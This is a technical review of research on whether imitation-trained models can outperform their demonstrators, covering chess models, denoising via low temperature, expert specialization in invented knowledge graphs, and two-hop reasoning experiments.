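Zhang and colleagues varied diversity directly in an artificial problem. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a correct rule with random noise added, and a simple model learned from 10,000 of their answers. The model beat the best expert when the noise was large and the temperature low. This supports the mechanism, but the researchers drew each expert's noise independently, and it is uncertain whether people's errors are independent.

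### Small samples, indirect ratings and the clock

Three hundred games give only a rough rating. Badanin puts the 95% margin of error at about 70 points for 100 games and 50 for 200, which implies about 40 for 300. ChessFormer 1000's lead of at least 450 points over its cutoff and ChessFormer 1300's lead of around 200 are both far larger than that. The negative result for ChessFormer 1500 is less certain, because 300 games would probably not reveal a true lead of 30 points.

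Illegal moves may also have held it back. Frisoni and colleagues found that their copies of grandmasters, text models of the same size, finished only about 78% to 87% of games without an illegal move. When they restricted the five best copies to legal moves, the scores rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. The ChessFormers had five attempts at each move, but at temperature 0.001 all five are nearly the same. Badanin's retest of ChessFormer 1500 did enforce legal moves, but it used a different rating scale, so its figure of 1733 doesn't show whether the model would have passed 1500 on Lichess with legal moves enforced.

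The ratings are also indirect. The Maia accounts got their ratings from games against people, the Stockfish levels from games against those accounts, and the ChessFormers from games against Stockfish. This method is reliable only if a program does equally well against different opponents of the same rating, which can be far from true. In Badanin's tests, two programs rated 2001 and 2021 from games against Stockfish both lost matches to a model rated 1890. An error that large could not erase the result for ChessFormer 1000, but it could account for a good part of ChessFormer 1300's lead.

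Time pressure is a subtler problem, because most online games are fast and people make poor moves when they have seconds left. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded from their tests every move made with less than 30 seconds remaining, since such moves may be random. Badanin reports that 24.5% of blitz games, in which each player typically has three to eight minutes, end because someone runs out of time. Zhang and colleagues filtered their data by rating but not by speed, so a person rated 1000 earned that rating partly through haste, while a ChessFormer never runs out of time. The same people might find many of the better moves if they had ten minutes to think.

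Removing errors that people made in a hurry is still denoising, so the model does outperform its demonstrators as they actually played. But the 450 points are not evidence that it plays better than those people could with more time. Time pressure cannot explain the effect of temperature, however, because the model plays without time pressure at every setting.

### Copies of strong players

If low temperature mainly removes scattered mistakes, models that copy strong players should improve on them less, because strong players make fewer such mistakes. In the evidence up to 2026, these models usually don't even match the players they copied.

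A different team, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), made the clearest comparison in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess blitz games and included both players' ratings in its input so that they could set the level it should imitate. Several versions of Allie and one of Maia then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess, so the comparison doesn't depend on a long chain of bots.

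| Version of Allie | Performance against players rated 1100 | Performance against players rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, set to the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Greedy, always set to 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Adaptive search, set to the opponent's level | 1196 | 2528 |

At temperature 1, Allie was roughly an even match for opponents below 2100, as one would expect of a faithful imitator. Against opponents rated 2500, the first two versions were both set to 2500 and differed only in temperature. Greedy decoding added 124 points, so denoising still helped, but the model remained 240 points below the players it was imitating.

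The third version closed the gap by searching possible continuations, searching more in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. It judged those continuations with a second output, which the team had trained to predict who would win. This goes beyond imitation because game results carry information about which positions are good. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) had found something similar in chess and Go in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. Imitation alone may not match expert players, but a search that stayed close to the imitated moves made the program both stronger and better at predicting people's moves.

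A likely reason is that strong players calculate, so they can reject a natural-looking move that loses to a reply three moves later. A network that chooses its move in one step has to recognise such moves by pattern. When it fails, the error comes from the network rather than from the players it copied, so mixing many players' choices does not correct it.

Models that copy individual grandmasters fall much further short. Frisoni and colleagues trained such models on the games of ten grandmasters whose ratings averaged 2817. Against Stockfish's lowest level, which a grandmaster should beat in practically every game, the copies scored between 58% and 66%. With illegal moves ruled out, the best five averaged 77%. A model that switched between those five copies beat each of them but was still far weaker than the real players.

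Badanin started from a much better base model, trained first on a billion games between players rated 1800 or more and then on 26 million games featuring players rated 2200 or more. Badanin then trained a separate copy on the games of each of 14 leading players, including Magnus Carlsen. All 14 copies rated between 1850 and 1910 on Stockfish's scale, compared with 1890 for the base model. The copy of Carlsen would score about 36% of the points against an engine weakened to 2000. Badanin attributes the results to a shortage of data, since even Carlsen's 17,561 games are few for this purpose, and concludes that the copies mostly failed to pick up a personal style. The copy of Hikaru Nakamura moved closest to its player's choices and lost the most strength.

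Better networks recover some of the lost strength. In *Chessformer* (no relation to the ChessFormers above), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves in blitz games, the best result so far. They excluded moves made under time pressure from its training. In Badanin's tests, Maia-3, set to imitate players rated 2800, reached 2271 on Stockfish's scale, nearly 400 points above the copies of Carlsen and the others, with fewer than half as many parameters. Part of the weaker copies' shortfall therefore came from their networks and training, not from a fixed limit on imitation.

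Even a copy of a much stronger player falls short in the same way. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks on Stockfish's evaluations of moves, which carry more information than a record of the moves it chose. Without any search, the best network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess. It was still weaker than Stockfish, which gets its strength from searching and makes so few mistakes that a copy has very little to correct.

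## The theory of 2023 and 2024: why pooling is not enough

The ChessFormers beat the players they copied only at low temperatures, and only when those players were weak. A year before those results, researchers and bloggers were already arguing about the general question of whether a model that learns only by predicting what people write can outperform them.

### The argument about a ceiling

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, sets out the case for a ceiling before rejecting it. The argument is that a model can predict human text just by modeling the humans who wrote it. Nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, for example, so it does not appear in the text and a model has no need to know it. *Pushing language models beyond superhuman performance*, a note from January 2023, took a similar view. It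 credited training on human feedback with carrying models past human performance, and claimed that the usual prediction objective could not do this. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, wrote that systems which learn from human demonstrations or judgments "would be upper-bounded by human capabilities". In 2026, AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* still treated the ceiling as a common argument that needed an answer.

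The LessWrong post's answer is that text carries information about the world as well as about the people who wrote it. If the internet contains many games between copies of the chess engine Stockfish, the best possible predictor of those games has to play like Stockfish, even if a human typed in every move. A model that did this would exceed human ability, but it wouldn't strictly be transcendence, because the demonstrator in those games is Stockfish and the model only matches it. A commenter's stronger example is the results section of a scientific paper, which reports something the researchers could not predict, or they would not have needed to run the experiment.

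Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. Suppose a web page lists numbers such as 8,633 followed by their prime factors, 89 and 97. Whoever made the list picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right sees 8,633 first and has to factor it. Writers may also spend hours on a passage that the model must predict in a fixed number of steps per word. Yudkowsky compared the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can predict and act out their errors without being equally error-prone herself.

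Some readers thought the comparison was confused, since people also face prediction tasks with no upper limit, such as anticipating what they are about to see. Yudkowsky replied that he meant the post only to rebut the claim that training on human text cannot produce abilities beyond those of its writers. That narrower point seems right, but it concerns what the training encourages, and a model may fall far short of that. Another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that Yudkowsky had given no reason to think existing kinds of network could ever predict that well.

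A model can also be good at predicting text without being good at writing it. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were consistently worse at guessing the next token than a model roughly the size and quality of GPT-1, OpenAI's first language model, which could not generally write coherent text. A model that draws its words from well-estimated frequencies will also reproduce the writers' mistakes at their usual rate. Similarly, Yudkowsky's actress must reproduce her character's errors to perform the part faithfully, however much she knows.

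### Cunningham's five routes

Cunningham's 2023 essay starts from a case where the imitator does no better than the person it imitates. One person writes down everything they have observed, and a computer with the same background assumptions learns to predict that person's answers. The two then agree on every question. If the person writes down only part of what they know, the computer generally does worse. Cunningham describes five ways an imitator could still outperform the people it imitates.

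The first is noise. People give different answers to the same question, so a model that consistently gives the average answer has an advantage. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* makes this argument with an example from 1906, when the statistician Francis Galton collected 787 guesses of the weight of an ox at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. According to the post, a language model can therefore be at most as wise as the crowd, which can be wiser than any of its members. One commenter objected that most human error might be bias rather than noise, in which case the crowd would be little wiser than its members. The post also counts every departure from the most likely word as noise, though some of those departures are surely what makes a text worth reading.

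Second, people specialize and tend to write about what they know, so a model that predicts the usual answer to a question often gives a specialist's answer. The model's answer can be wrong when the people who write most about a topic are the least accurate. In October 2023, for example, Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos, and it listed them as if they were facts.

Cunningham calls the third route interpolation and demonstrates it with a small linear model. A farming example works the same way. Suppose water and manure each add a fixed amount to a field's harvest. Two farmers both know that a field yields 10 tonnes with water and manure. One also knows that it yields 7 with manure alone, and the other that it yields 8 with water alone. Neither has seen an untreated field. A model trained on both farmers' notes can infer that water adds 3 tonnes and manure 2, so an untreated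 field should yield 5. This only works if the effects are in fact additive and the model treats them that way.

Cunningham had not found a clear-cut, real question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could. Cunningham mentions that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text, and infers that it could give a Catalan speaker information that no Catalan speaker has. That is plausible, but such an answer combines a language with a fact that somebody already knew.

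The fourth route depends on priors, the assumptions a learner brings to the data. If a model is quicker than people to notice cycles, it might learn a regularity in old astronomical records that the astronomers had missed. Its answer would then depend heavily on the prompt. The model should repeat the human theory's errors if it is asked where Venus will be on 16 June, but it should give the planet's actual position if it is asked to continue an observation record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Cunningham offered this as a hypothetical and knew of no clear case of a language model beating people in this way.

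The last route is tacit knowledge. People can often recognise a persuasive speech or a beautiful picture without being able to produce one. A model that has learned their judgments can search for an output that they would rate highly. Cunningham cites Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People then preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the human summarisers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted. Training on ratings also goes beyond imitation.

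*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) had given two reasons why human performance is not an upper limit for language models. The models train on far more text than any person reads, and many then go through reinforcement learning, which can teach them to give helpful answers that nobody has demonstrated. Cunningham matches the first reason to specialization and the second to tacit knowledge. The first seems to cover interpolation too, since Bowman expects models to synthesise what they have read as well as memorise it.

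Cunningham found little evidence of superhuman performance from any of these routes in 2023, partly because many tests treated human answers as correct. A model that was right where the human labellers were wrong would lose marks.

### A faithful copy earns the average

Zhang and colleagues studied the noise route mathematically. In their setting, a situation x comes up at random, and one of k equally likely demonstrators responds. The model is trained to predict these responses. Because it has unlimited data and can fit any distribution, it learns exactly the mixture of the demonstrators' response distributions.

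Their Proposition 1 is that this model, if it draws its outputs from the learned probabilities, can never beat the best demonstrator. The proof takes only a few lines. Let r(x, y) be the reward for output y in situation x. The average reward of demonstrator i in that situation is

rₓ(fᵢ) = Σ fᵢ(y) × r(x, y), summed over all outputs y

To get the model's average reward in the same situation, replace fᵢ(y) with the mixture's probability, [f₁(y) + … + fₖ(y)] / k. The sum then splits into k separate sums, one for each demonstrator:

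rₓ(mixture) = [rₓ(f₁) + … + rₓ(fₖ)] / k

This holds in every situation, so it also holds for R, the average over all the situations in the test:

R(mixture) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k

The model's reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards, so it cannot be higher than the best demonstrator's. If three demonstrators earn 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the model earns 0.5.

This holds even when the demonstrators supply unequal shares of the data. If the best of those three supplied 80% and the others 10% each, the model would earn 0.64, still less than that demonstrator's 0.7. Any fixed shares give a weighted average, which can't exceed the best demonstrator's score. The argument fails only when the shares change with the situation, as they do when Abreu and colleagues let specialists write more about their own subjects.

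The proof also holds when the reward measures something bad. The five letter-writers in the earlier example flatter in 26% of their letters on average, so a faithful copy of the group does too. Pooling alone cannot make flattery or deception more frequent than it is in the data. If a model trained on evenly sampled demonstrators shows more of either over single choices, the cause must be the sampling rule, an imperfect fit to the data or later training.

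This is compatible with Goldberg's study, where formulas fitted to psychologists' ratings beat most of the psychologists without any change of temperature. A regression always outputs its predicted average instead of drawing a rating at random, and Proposition 1 doesn't cover fixed rules like this. In the earlier example of two people who guess 90 and 110 when the right answer is 100, a model that samples from the mixture is always off by 10, as they are, while a model that outputs the mean is exactly right. In the argument about noise, Cunningham also assumes a model that always gives the average answer, so Proposition 1 doesn't cover that case either.

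### When low temperature is enough

For models that pick from a list of options, the fixed rule is greedy decoding. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with Ben, who has never played chess, facing an opponent rated 1400 in front of an auditorium full of 1000-rated players. Before each of Ben's moves, the audience shouts suggestions, and he plays the loudest one. Most of the players will not overlook the same danger at the same moment, so Ben plays better than any one of them would.

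The winning move needs only more votes than any other, although Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote. This rule can help or hurt. If 30% of the audience shout the same blunder and the other 70% divide evenly among four good moves, each good move gets 17.5%, so Ben plays the blunder even though most of the audience chose good moves.

Proposition 2 states that greedy decoding beats the best demonstrator if and only if the model beats that demonstrator at every temperature from zero up to some temperature below 1. As the temperature falls towards zero, the model's probabilities approach those of greedy decoding, so its average reward approaches the greedy reward. If the greedy reward is even slightly higher than the best demonstrator's, the model's reward must also be higher once the temperature is low enough. The converse holds because greedy decoding is the case of temperature zero.

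Under the proposition, therefore, whether low temperature helps depends on whether the most common choice in the data, taken over all situations, earns more than the best demonstrator does.

It also leaves open what happens at intermediate temperatures, where a model can transcend even when greedy decoding fails. Suppose a person faces two equally frequent kinds of yes-or-no question and is right 60% of the time on the first kind and 49% on the second, or 54.5% overall. A greedy copy is always right on the first kind and always wrong on the second, so it is right 50% of the time overall. At temperature 0.25, with the usual temperature scaling, the copy is right about 84% of the time on the first kind and 46% on the second, or 65% overall. Moderate sharpening helps a lot where the person is usually right and does little harm where the person's answers are almost evenly split.

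In their proofs, Zhang and colleagues apply temperature by using the *softmax* function directly on the probabilities, rather than the usual power rule. They divide each probability by the temperature, take the exponential and rescale the results to add up to 1. For the five chess players, whose mixture gave the good move 40% and each of five blunders 12%, the two rules give very different results until the temperature is very low.

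| Temperature | Good move, usual rule | Good move, formula in the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 38% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 98% |

At temperature 1, the formula in the proofs makes the model worse than the players it copied. It also gives some probability to moves nobody plays, because the exponential of zero is 1. With 26 such moves on the board, the good move's share at temperature 1 would drop to 4.5%. This looks like a mistake, since the same paper describes temperature 1 as the original distribution when it reports the chess experiments. The propositions still hold, because Proposition 1 uses the mixture without any temperature formula and the others depend only on the greedy limit, where the two rules agree. But a temperature calculated from the formula would not apply to a real model.

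Zhang and colleagues also tested low temperatures outside chess, on language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The answers improved as the temperature fell. This supports using a low temperature for such questions, but it does not show transcendence, because they did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training text.

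### Random slips and separate specialities

Proposition 3 is about a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes responds at random. Suppose there are ten possible answers and the demonstrator picks one blindly 80% of the time. The demonstrator then gives the right answer 28% of the time, 20% from knowledge and 8% by luck, and each wrong answer 8% of the time. A greedy copy, which always gives the demonstrator's most common answer, is therefore always right, even though the demonstrator is wrong 72% of the time.

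This is an idealised version of what the flight-simulator researchers believed they had seen when pruning removed a pilot's slips. The proof depends on slips scattering evenly over all the answers, which people's slips seldom do. If none of this demonstrator's slips landed on the right answer by luck, and more than a quarter landed on the same wrong answer, that answer would be more common than the right one and the greedy copy would always choose it.

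For Proposition 4, Zhang and colleagues assume several demonstrators who are each perfect in one area and guess at random everywhere else. For example, one quiz player might know only geography, another only music and a third only chemistry. Each question has four options, and a third of the questions come from each subject. On average, each player correctly answers all the questions in their own subject and a quarter of those in the other two, for a score of 50%.

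On a chemistry question, the chemist always picks the right option and the other two players pick it a quarter of the time. The right option's share of the mixture is therefore (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3, or 50%, and each wrong option has about 17%. A model that samples from the mixture scores 50%, the same as each player's average over the three subjects. At temperature 0.5, under the usual rule, it scores 75%. A greedy model gets every question right in all three subjects. For the model to beat every player, the test must include at least two of the subjects, because the chemist is perfect on chemistry alone and the model can only tie.

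In this example everyone answers every question equally often, and the chemist wins because the other players' guesses cancel out. This is more fragile than Cunningham's specialization, where people who know no chemistry mostly stay out of the discussion. If the two non-chemists share a misconception, and each picks the same wrong option more than 62.5% of the time while dividing their other guesses evenly, they outvote the chemist.

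That margin shrinks as the group grows, because there is still only one chemist. With k players who each know a different subject, the misconception wins once the non-chemists choose it with a probability above (k + 2)/(4(k − 1)). For 11 players this threshold is 32.5%. For 101 players it is just under 26%, barely above the 25% that blind guessing would give. In a large and evenly sampled crowd, a very slight shared leaning towards one wrong answer can therefore outweigh the only person who knows. Adding people helps when it brings in more people who know the answer, or when the mistakes are scattered.

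### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the model has unlimited data and can fit any distribution. Real models meet neither assumption, which may help or hurt them. A model may be too simple to reproduce a person's slips, as Goldberg's formulas were, and so avoid them without any change in temperature. But a small chess model also makes mistakes of its own.

The theory also requires every demonstrator to respond to every kind of situation, and the training data to cover every situation in the test. Most chess games don't meet this requirement because most middlegame positions are unique, which leaves no votes to count. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model fills the gap by treating similar positions alike. In support, they plot the model's internal representations of many positions, which tend to group by which side is winning. The plot makes the suggestion more plausible,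 but it does not show that players' errors cancel across similar positions as they would in repetitions of the same one.

The examples in Propositions 3 and 4 also need errors that do not pile up on one wrong answer. Researchers often call this condition independent or uncorrelated errors, which can be misleading because independent errors can still pile up. Suppose five players, without consulting each other, each play the same tempting blunder 60% of the time in a certain position. Their errors in that position are independent, since knowing that one player blundered doesn't help us predict whether the next will. Greedy decoding still chooses the blunder every time, because it is the most common move. Players who learned chess from the same book may well share blunders like this.

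Zhang and colleagues expected that people worried about superintelligent AI might cite their paper as evidence of a threat. They cautioned that they had found "just denoising of errors" and no evidence that low temperature leads to novel abstract reasoning. *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* treats this caution as evidence against artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Removing errors is no sign of new ideas, but this reading goes too far because the proofs do not address interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge, and most chatbots' training goes beyond imitation.

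One commenter on the LessWrong post about GPT-N imagined prompting a future model with a heading that announced a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In the commenter's scenario, the most likely continuation was a real proof. If one of today's leading models produced such a proof, it would not show that predicting human text is enough, because those models have also had a lot of training beyond imitation.

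## Specialists who write about what they know: the experiments of 2025

The 2024 proofs assume that everyone supplies an equal share of the answers on each topic, so a chemist answers no more chemistry questions than someone who knows nothing about the subject. In practice, chemists write a large part of the text about chemistry. Abreu and colleagues dropped the assumption and tested what happens when people write mostly about what they know.

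They divide transcendence into three kinds. *Skill denoising* is the effect seen in the chess models, where all the demonstrators respond to the same situations and their separate errors cancel. *Skill selection* occurs when demonstrators know different subjects and each writes mainly about their own, so the model's answers on a subject come mostly from people who know it. *Skill generalization* is combining what several demonstrators know to answer a question that none of them could answer. These match the first three of Cunningham's five routes (noise, specialization and interpolation).

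### A world of invented facts

The researchers invented a world so that they could control exactly what each demonstrator knew. They took the structure of a network of facts based on Wikidata, a public database, and had the language model GPT-4o-mini replace the real names with fictional ones, so that no language model could have learned the facts beforehand. The resulting *knowledge graph* has about 25,000 entities, such as people, places and countries, and 54,500 facts of 39 types that link them. For example, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and the head of government of Galadron Abyss is Morrathis Voidstrider.

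Each simulated expert has a private copy of the graph in which some facts are false. The researchers made each false fact by replacing one of the two names in a true fact with another of the same type, such as one person with another. An expert's beliefs never change, so one with a false belief about where Glimmerhold died repeats it every time. A program produced the training text by repeatedly picking an entity from an expert's copy and writing a paragraph about it, with one plain sentence per fact.

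The team then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on these paragraphs and had it complete sentences such as "The place of death of Glimmerhold is". An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the answer in the true graph.

### How a correct minority wins

In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same proportion of the facts and wrote about all of them. The researchers drew each expert's errors separately. A model trained on 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts got more than 80% of the facts right under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to 20%, as expected if it copied the experts faithfully.

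The correct answer can get the most votes even when four in five experts are wrong. Suppose the question is where somebody died, and the graph contains 200 places besides the right one. About 20 of the 100 experts name the right place. The other 80 scatter over the 200 wrong places, and it is very unlikely that any of those gets more than four votes. As with Condorcet's jurors, this advantage disappears when a question has few possible answers. With only four wrong places, each would get about 20 votes, as many as the right one.

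The model needs many experts because each expert's beliefs are fixed. A single expert repeats the same falsehoods, so a low temperature cannot remove them from a copy as it could remove the earlier demonstrator's random mistakes. Suppose each expert knows 20% of the facts, no two experts give the same wrong answer, and the model breaks ties at random. A greedy copy would then be right 20% of the time with one expert, 23% with three, 65% with ten and 99% with 30. The real model fell somewhat short of this ideal even with 100 experts, perhaps because it did not learn exactly how often each answer appeared or because some questions had few possible answers.

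Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the effects of random and consistent errors in training data. Small models learned from mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one training set the errors were random, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Under greedy decoding, the models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rules.

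The advantage appeared even when the model did not favour the correct solution overall. In models with 12 million parameters, the correct solution received only about 32% of the probability when Krestnikov compared it with every error the generator could have made. These models still solved 46.7% of test problems, against 31.7% for models trained on the false rules. Krestnikov concluded that the training had no inherent "truth compass".

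### Keeping to one's subject

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote among them can easily be wrong. Skill selection is another way to get the right answer, but it works only if people with the misconception write less about the subject than people who know better.

Take two experts who each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. Now suppose that each expert writes 80% of the text in their own field and 20% of the text in the other's. A model that samples from the learned probabilities will copy the specialist 80% of the time, so its accuracy in either field is

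0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

The model scores 78% and beats both experts without changing the temperature. The proof that a faithful copy scores only the average does not apply here, because the experts' shares of the text differ between the fields.

The result depends on who writes the most. The table's greedy decoding column is based on the assumptions that the experts' beliefs are fixed, as in the knowledge graph, and that the two experts never make the same mistake.

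| Share of a field's text written by its specialist | Sampling at temperature 1 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 78% | 90% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 20% | 42% | 30% |

Greedy decoding follows whoever writes more, which helps when that is the specialist and hurts when it is not.

The same calculation applies to faults. Suppose two copywriters advertise the same two products. Each exaggerates in 90% of their advertisements for one product and 30% for the other, but they exaggerate more about different products. Each also writes 80% of the advertisements for the product they exaggerate more about. A model that faithfully copies them will exaggerate 78% of the time, although each copywriter would exaggerate only 60% of the time if they wrote equally often about both products. Pooling alone can therefore increase the rate of a fault if the people most prone to it in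 a given situation also write most of the text there.

For two experts, Abreu and colleagues give a general condition. Call the experts a and b. For a model that samples at temperature 1 to beat both of them, the average over all test situations of

[reward(a) − reward(b)] × [share(a) − share(b)]

must be positive. Here reward(a) is a's average reward in a situation, and share(a) is the proportion of the text about that situation that a wrote. In other words, each expert should tend to write more where they are better. In the example with accuracies of 90% and 30%, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in a's field and (−0.6) × (−0.6) = 0.36 in b's, so the condition holds.

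The proof compares the model with one expert at a time. The model differs from a only when it copies b, so its lead over a in any situation is

share(b) × [reward(b) − reward(a)]

and its lead over b is

share(a) × [reward(a) − reward(b)]

The model transcends only if both leads are positive on average. Adding the two leads gives the condition, which is necessary but not sufficient because the sum can be positive even when one lead is negative.

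For example, suppose a is right 95% of the time in the first field and 85% in the second, while b is right 30% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. Each again writes 80% of the text in the field where they are the better one. The condition holds, with an average of 0.21, but the model is right 82% of the time in the first field and 89% in the second, or 85.5% overall, while a alone scores 90%. Copying b gains 4 percentage points over a in the second field but loses 13 in the first.

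In a larger group, one specialist may have to write a great deal. If 100 quiz players share a misconception about chemistry and the only chemist knows the right answer, a greedy model gives that answer only if the chemist writes more about the question than the 100 players combined.

To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 clusters of related facts, about 11 in each on average, and made experts more accurate in some clusters than in others. Overall, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the graph. When an expert wrote about an entity, the probability of including a given fact was

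α × s + (1 − α)

where s is the expert's accuracy in that fact's cluster, and α measures how strictly experts keep to their subject. At α = 0 they write about everything equally. At α = 1 they say nothing about clusters where they know nothing.

The researchers tried values of α between 0.8 and 1. The model reached high accuracy when there were enough experts and they kept closely to what they knew. The number of experts matters because somebody has to know each fact. If each of 100 experts knew a random 1% of the facts, about 37% of the facts would be unknown to all of them.

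Even an α of 0.8 allows a lot of uninformed writing. Suppose each expert knows some clusters perfectly and nothing about the rest. An expert is five times as likely to include a given familiar fact as a given unfamiliar one, but there are far more unfamiliar facts. This table gives the share of sentences that would be true.

| α | Experts who know 1% of the facts | Experts who know 10% of the facts |
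|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 92% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With enough experts, a faithful copy sampled at temperature 1 would also be right at roughly these rates. Each expert knows 1%, so a model that is right 5% of the time still transcends them, though it would be of little use.

Abreu and colleagues do not specify whether experts held the same false beliefs about the facts they did not know. If the false beliefs differed, denoising would also have raised the model's accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from selection. Shared misconceptions were the reason for studying selection, so it would be useful to repeat the experiment with false beliefs that many experts share.

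### Questions that no expert could answer

Skill generalization is harder. A *two-hop* question, such as "Who heads the government of the place where Glimmerhold died?", takes two facts to answer. If one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss and another knows who governs Galadron Abyss, neither can answer it alone.

For this test, Abreu and colleagues used a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, and experts who wrote no falsehoods. The model learned from 6 million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-hop sentences, each combining two facts from the same area of expertise. The team then tested it on about 65,000 two-hop questions that combined facts from different areas.

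| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guess the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Model answers at once | 34% |
| Same, after training on more varied phrasing | 37% |
| Model first writes the linking name | over 60% |

The 20% baseline is the fairer comparison, since even a model that can't combine facts may guess correctly. If the model guessed at that rate whenever it failed to combine the facts, it combined them on only about one question in six. It got nearly all the single facts right, so the problem wasn't a lack of knowledge. Adding more two-hop sentences to the training text steadily improved its accuracy. Varying the phrasing in the paragraphs of single facts also helped, but rewording the two-hop sentences made no difference.

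Writing the linking name, "Galadron Abyss", first helped much more. As Abreu and colleagues point out, this turns generalization into selection, because each step is a question that some expert could answer. The model learned to write this intermediate step from examples, so it was imitating that too.

They also offer a theoretical reason why a model might combine facts without writing anything down. A learner that prefers the simplest method that fits its data could memorise all 80,000 two-hop answers, which takes 80,000 table entries. It could instead store the single facts, which takes at most 54,500 entries, plus a procedure of fixed size for combining them. If that procedure takes less space than 25,500 entries, combining is simpler, and a perfect learner of this kind would get every question right. The actual model answered 34% of the questions correctly, so either the procedure takes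 more space than this or real training does not reliably find the simplest method.

Later experiments suggest that a model has to see a fact combined with others before it can combine that fact with something new. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people with birthdays, employers, friends and enemies. Models that had learned 97% of the single facts correctly answered only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when somebody's closest friend was born. The researchers then added text that combined facts about some of the people. The best GPT-2 model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people from that group who were not included in its later question-answering training. It still answered only about 1% correctly for people who had appeared only in single facts.

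The second of the two facts seems harder to use. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that could answer new two-hop questions only when the second fact had already served as the second step in a training example. They found that the network's early layers identified the linking entity, but its later layers had mostly learned to output answers that the early layers had already found, so they could not look up a second fact. Running the signal through the same layers twice, in a *looped* network, largely solved the problem.

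A loop may not be enough for a language model, which has to learn to predict every token and not just the answer. Zhang and Chen (2026) trained looped and ordinary networks this way in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. Both answered almost none of the two-hop questions whose linking entity had never appeared in a two-hop example. With a new looped design, accuracy on these questions rose during training and then fell.

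In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, the facts in the test questions could also have appeared in other two-hop sentences, each written by an expert who knew both of its facts. The 34% score may therefore depend on specialists having already combined those facts with others in their own fields.

Invented facts may also make models look worse than they are. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models as large as GPT-4o pairs of invented facts in separate documents. When the models didn't write out the steps, they did no better than chance at combining the two facts, but they could often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For instance, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

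Newer commercial models do much better on real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, without letting them write out any steps. GPT-4 got 9.7% right. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right with meaningless filler after the question and 46% without it. In an informal test of 24 prompts, Subramani found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle roughly four or five steps, even when some of the facts were fairly obscure. Subramani suspects that a looped design helps it.

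These results show that the low scores of 2025 were not a fixed limit on language models. The results are weaker evidence about imitation, because commercial models get a lot of later training and many people may know both facts that a question combines.

### How real writers differ

The simulated experts make scattered errors and, when α is high, say little about what they don't know. Real experts may differ in both respects. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) describes how experts apply sound reasoning from their own field to fields that look similar but work differently. According to the paper, they are more confident than novices on the same unfamiliar tasks, and their errors there are systematic. If many economists wrote about epidemics this way, they would add a lot of text outside their subject, and much of it might contain the same mistakes.

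On some subjects, the least informed people write the most. Cunningham suggests conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience as examples. In the two-expert example, a model did worse than either expert when specialists wrote only 20% of the text in their own field. Something similar may happen in Cunningham's linear model. If two people write down answers to every question, including those they can only guess at, Cunningham conjectures that the computer will learn the average of their beliefs. It would then do worse than each person on the questions that person had investigated.

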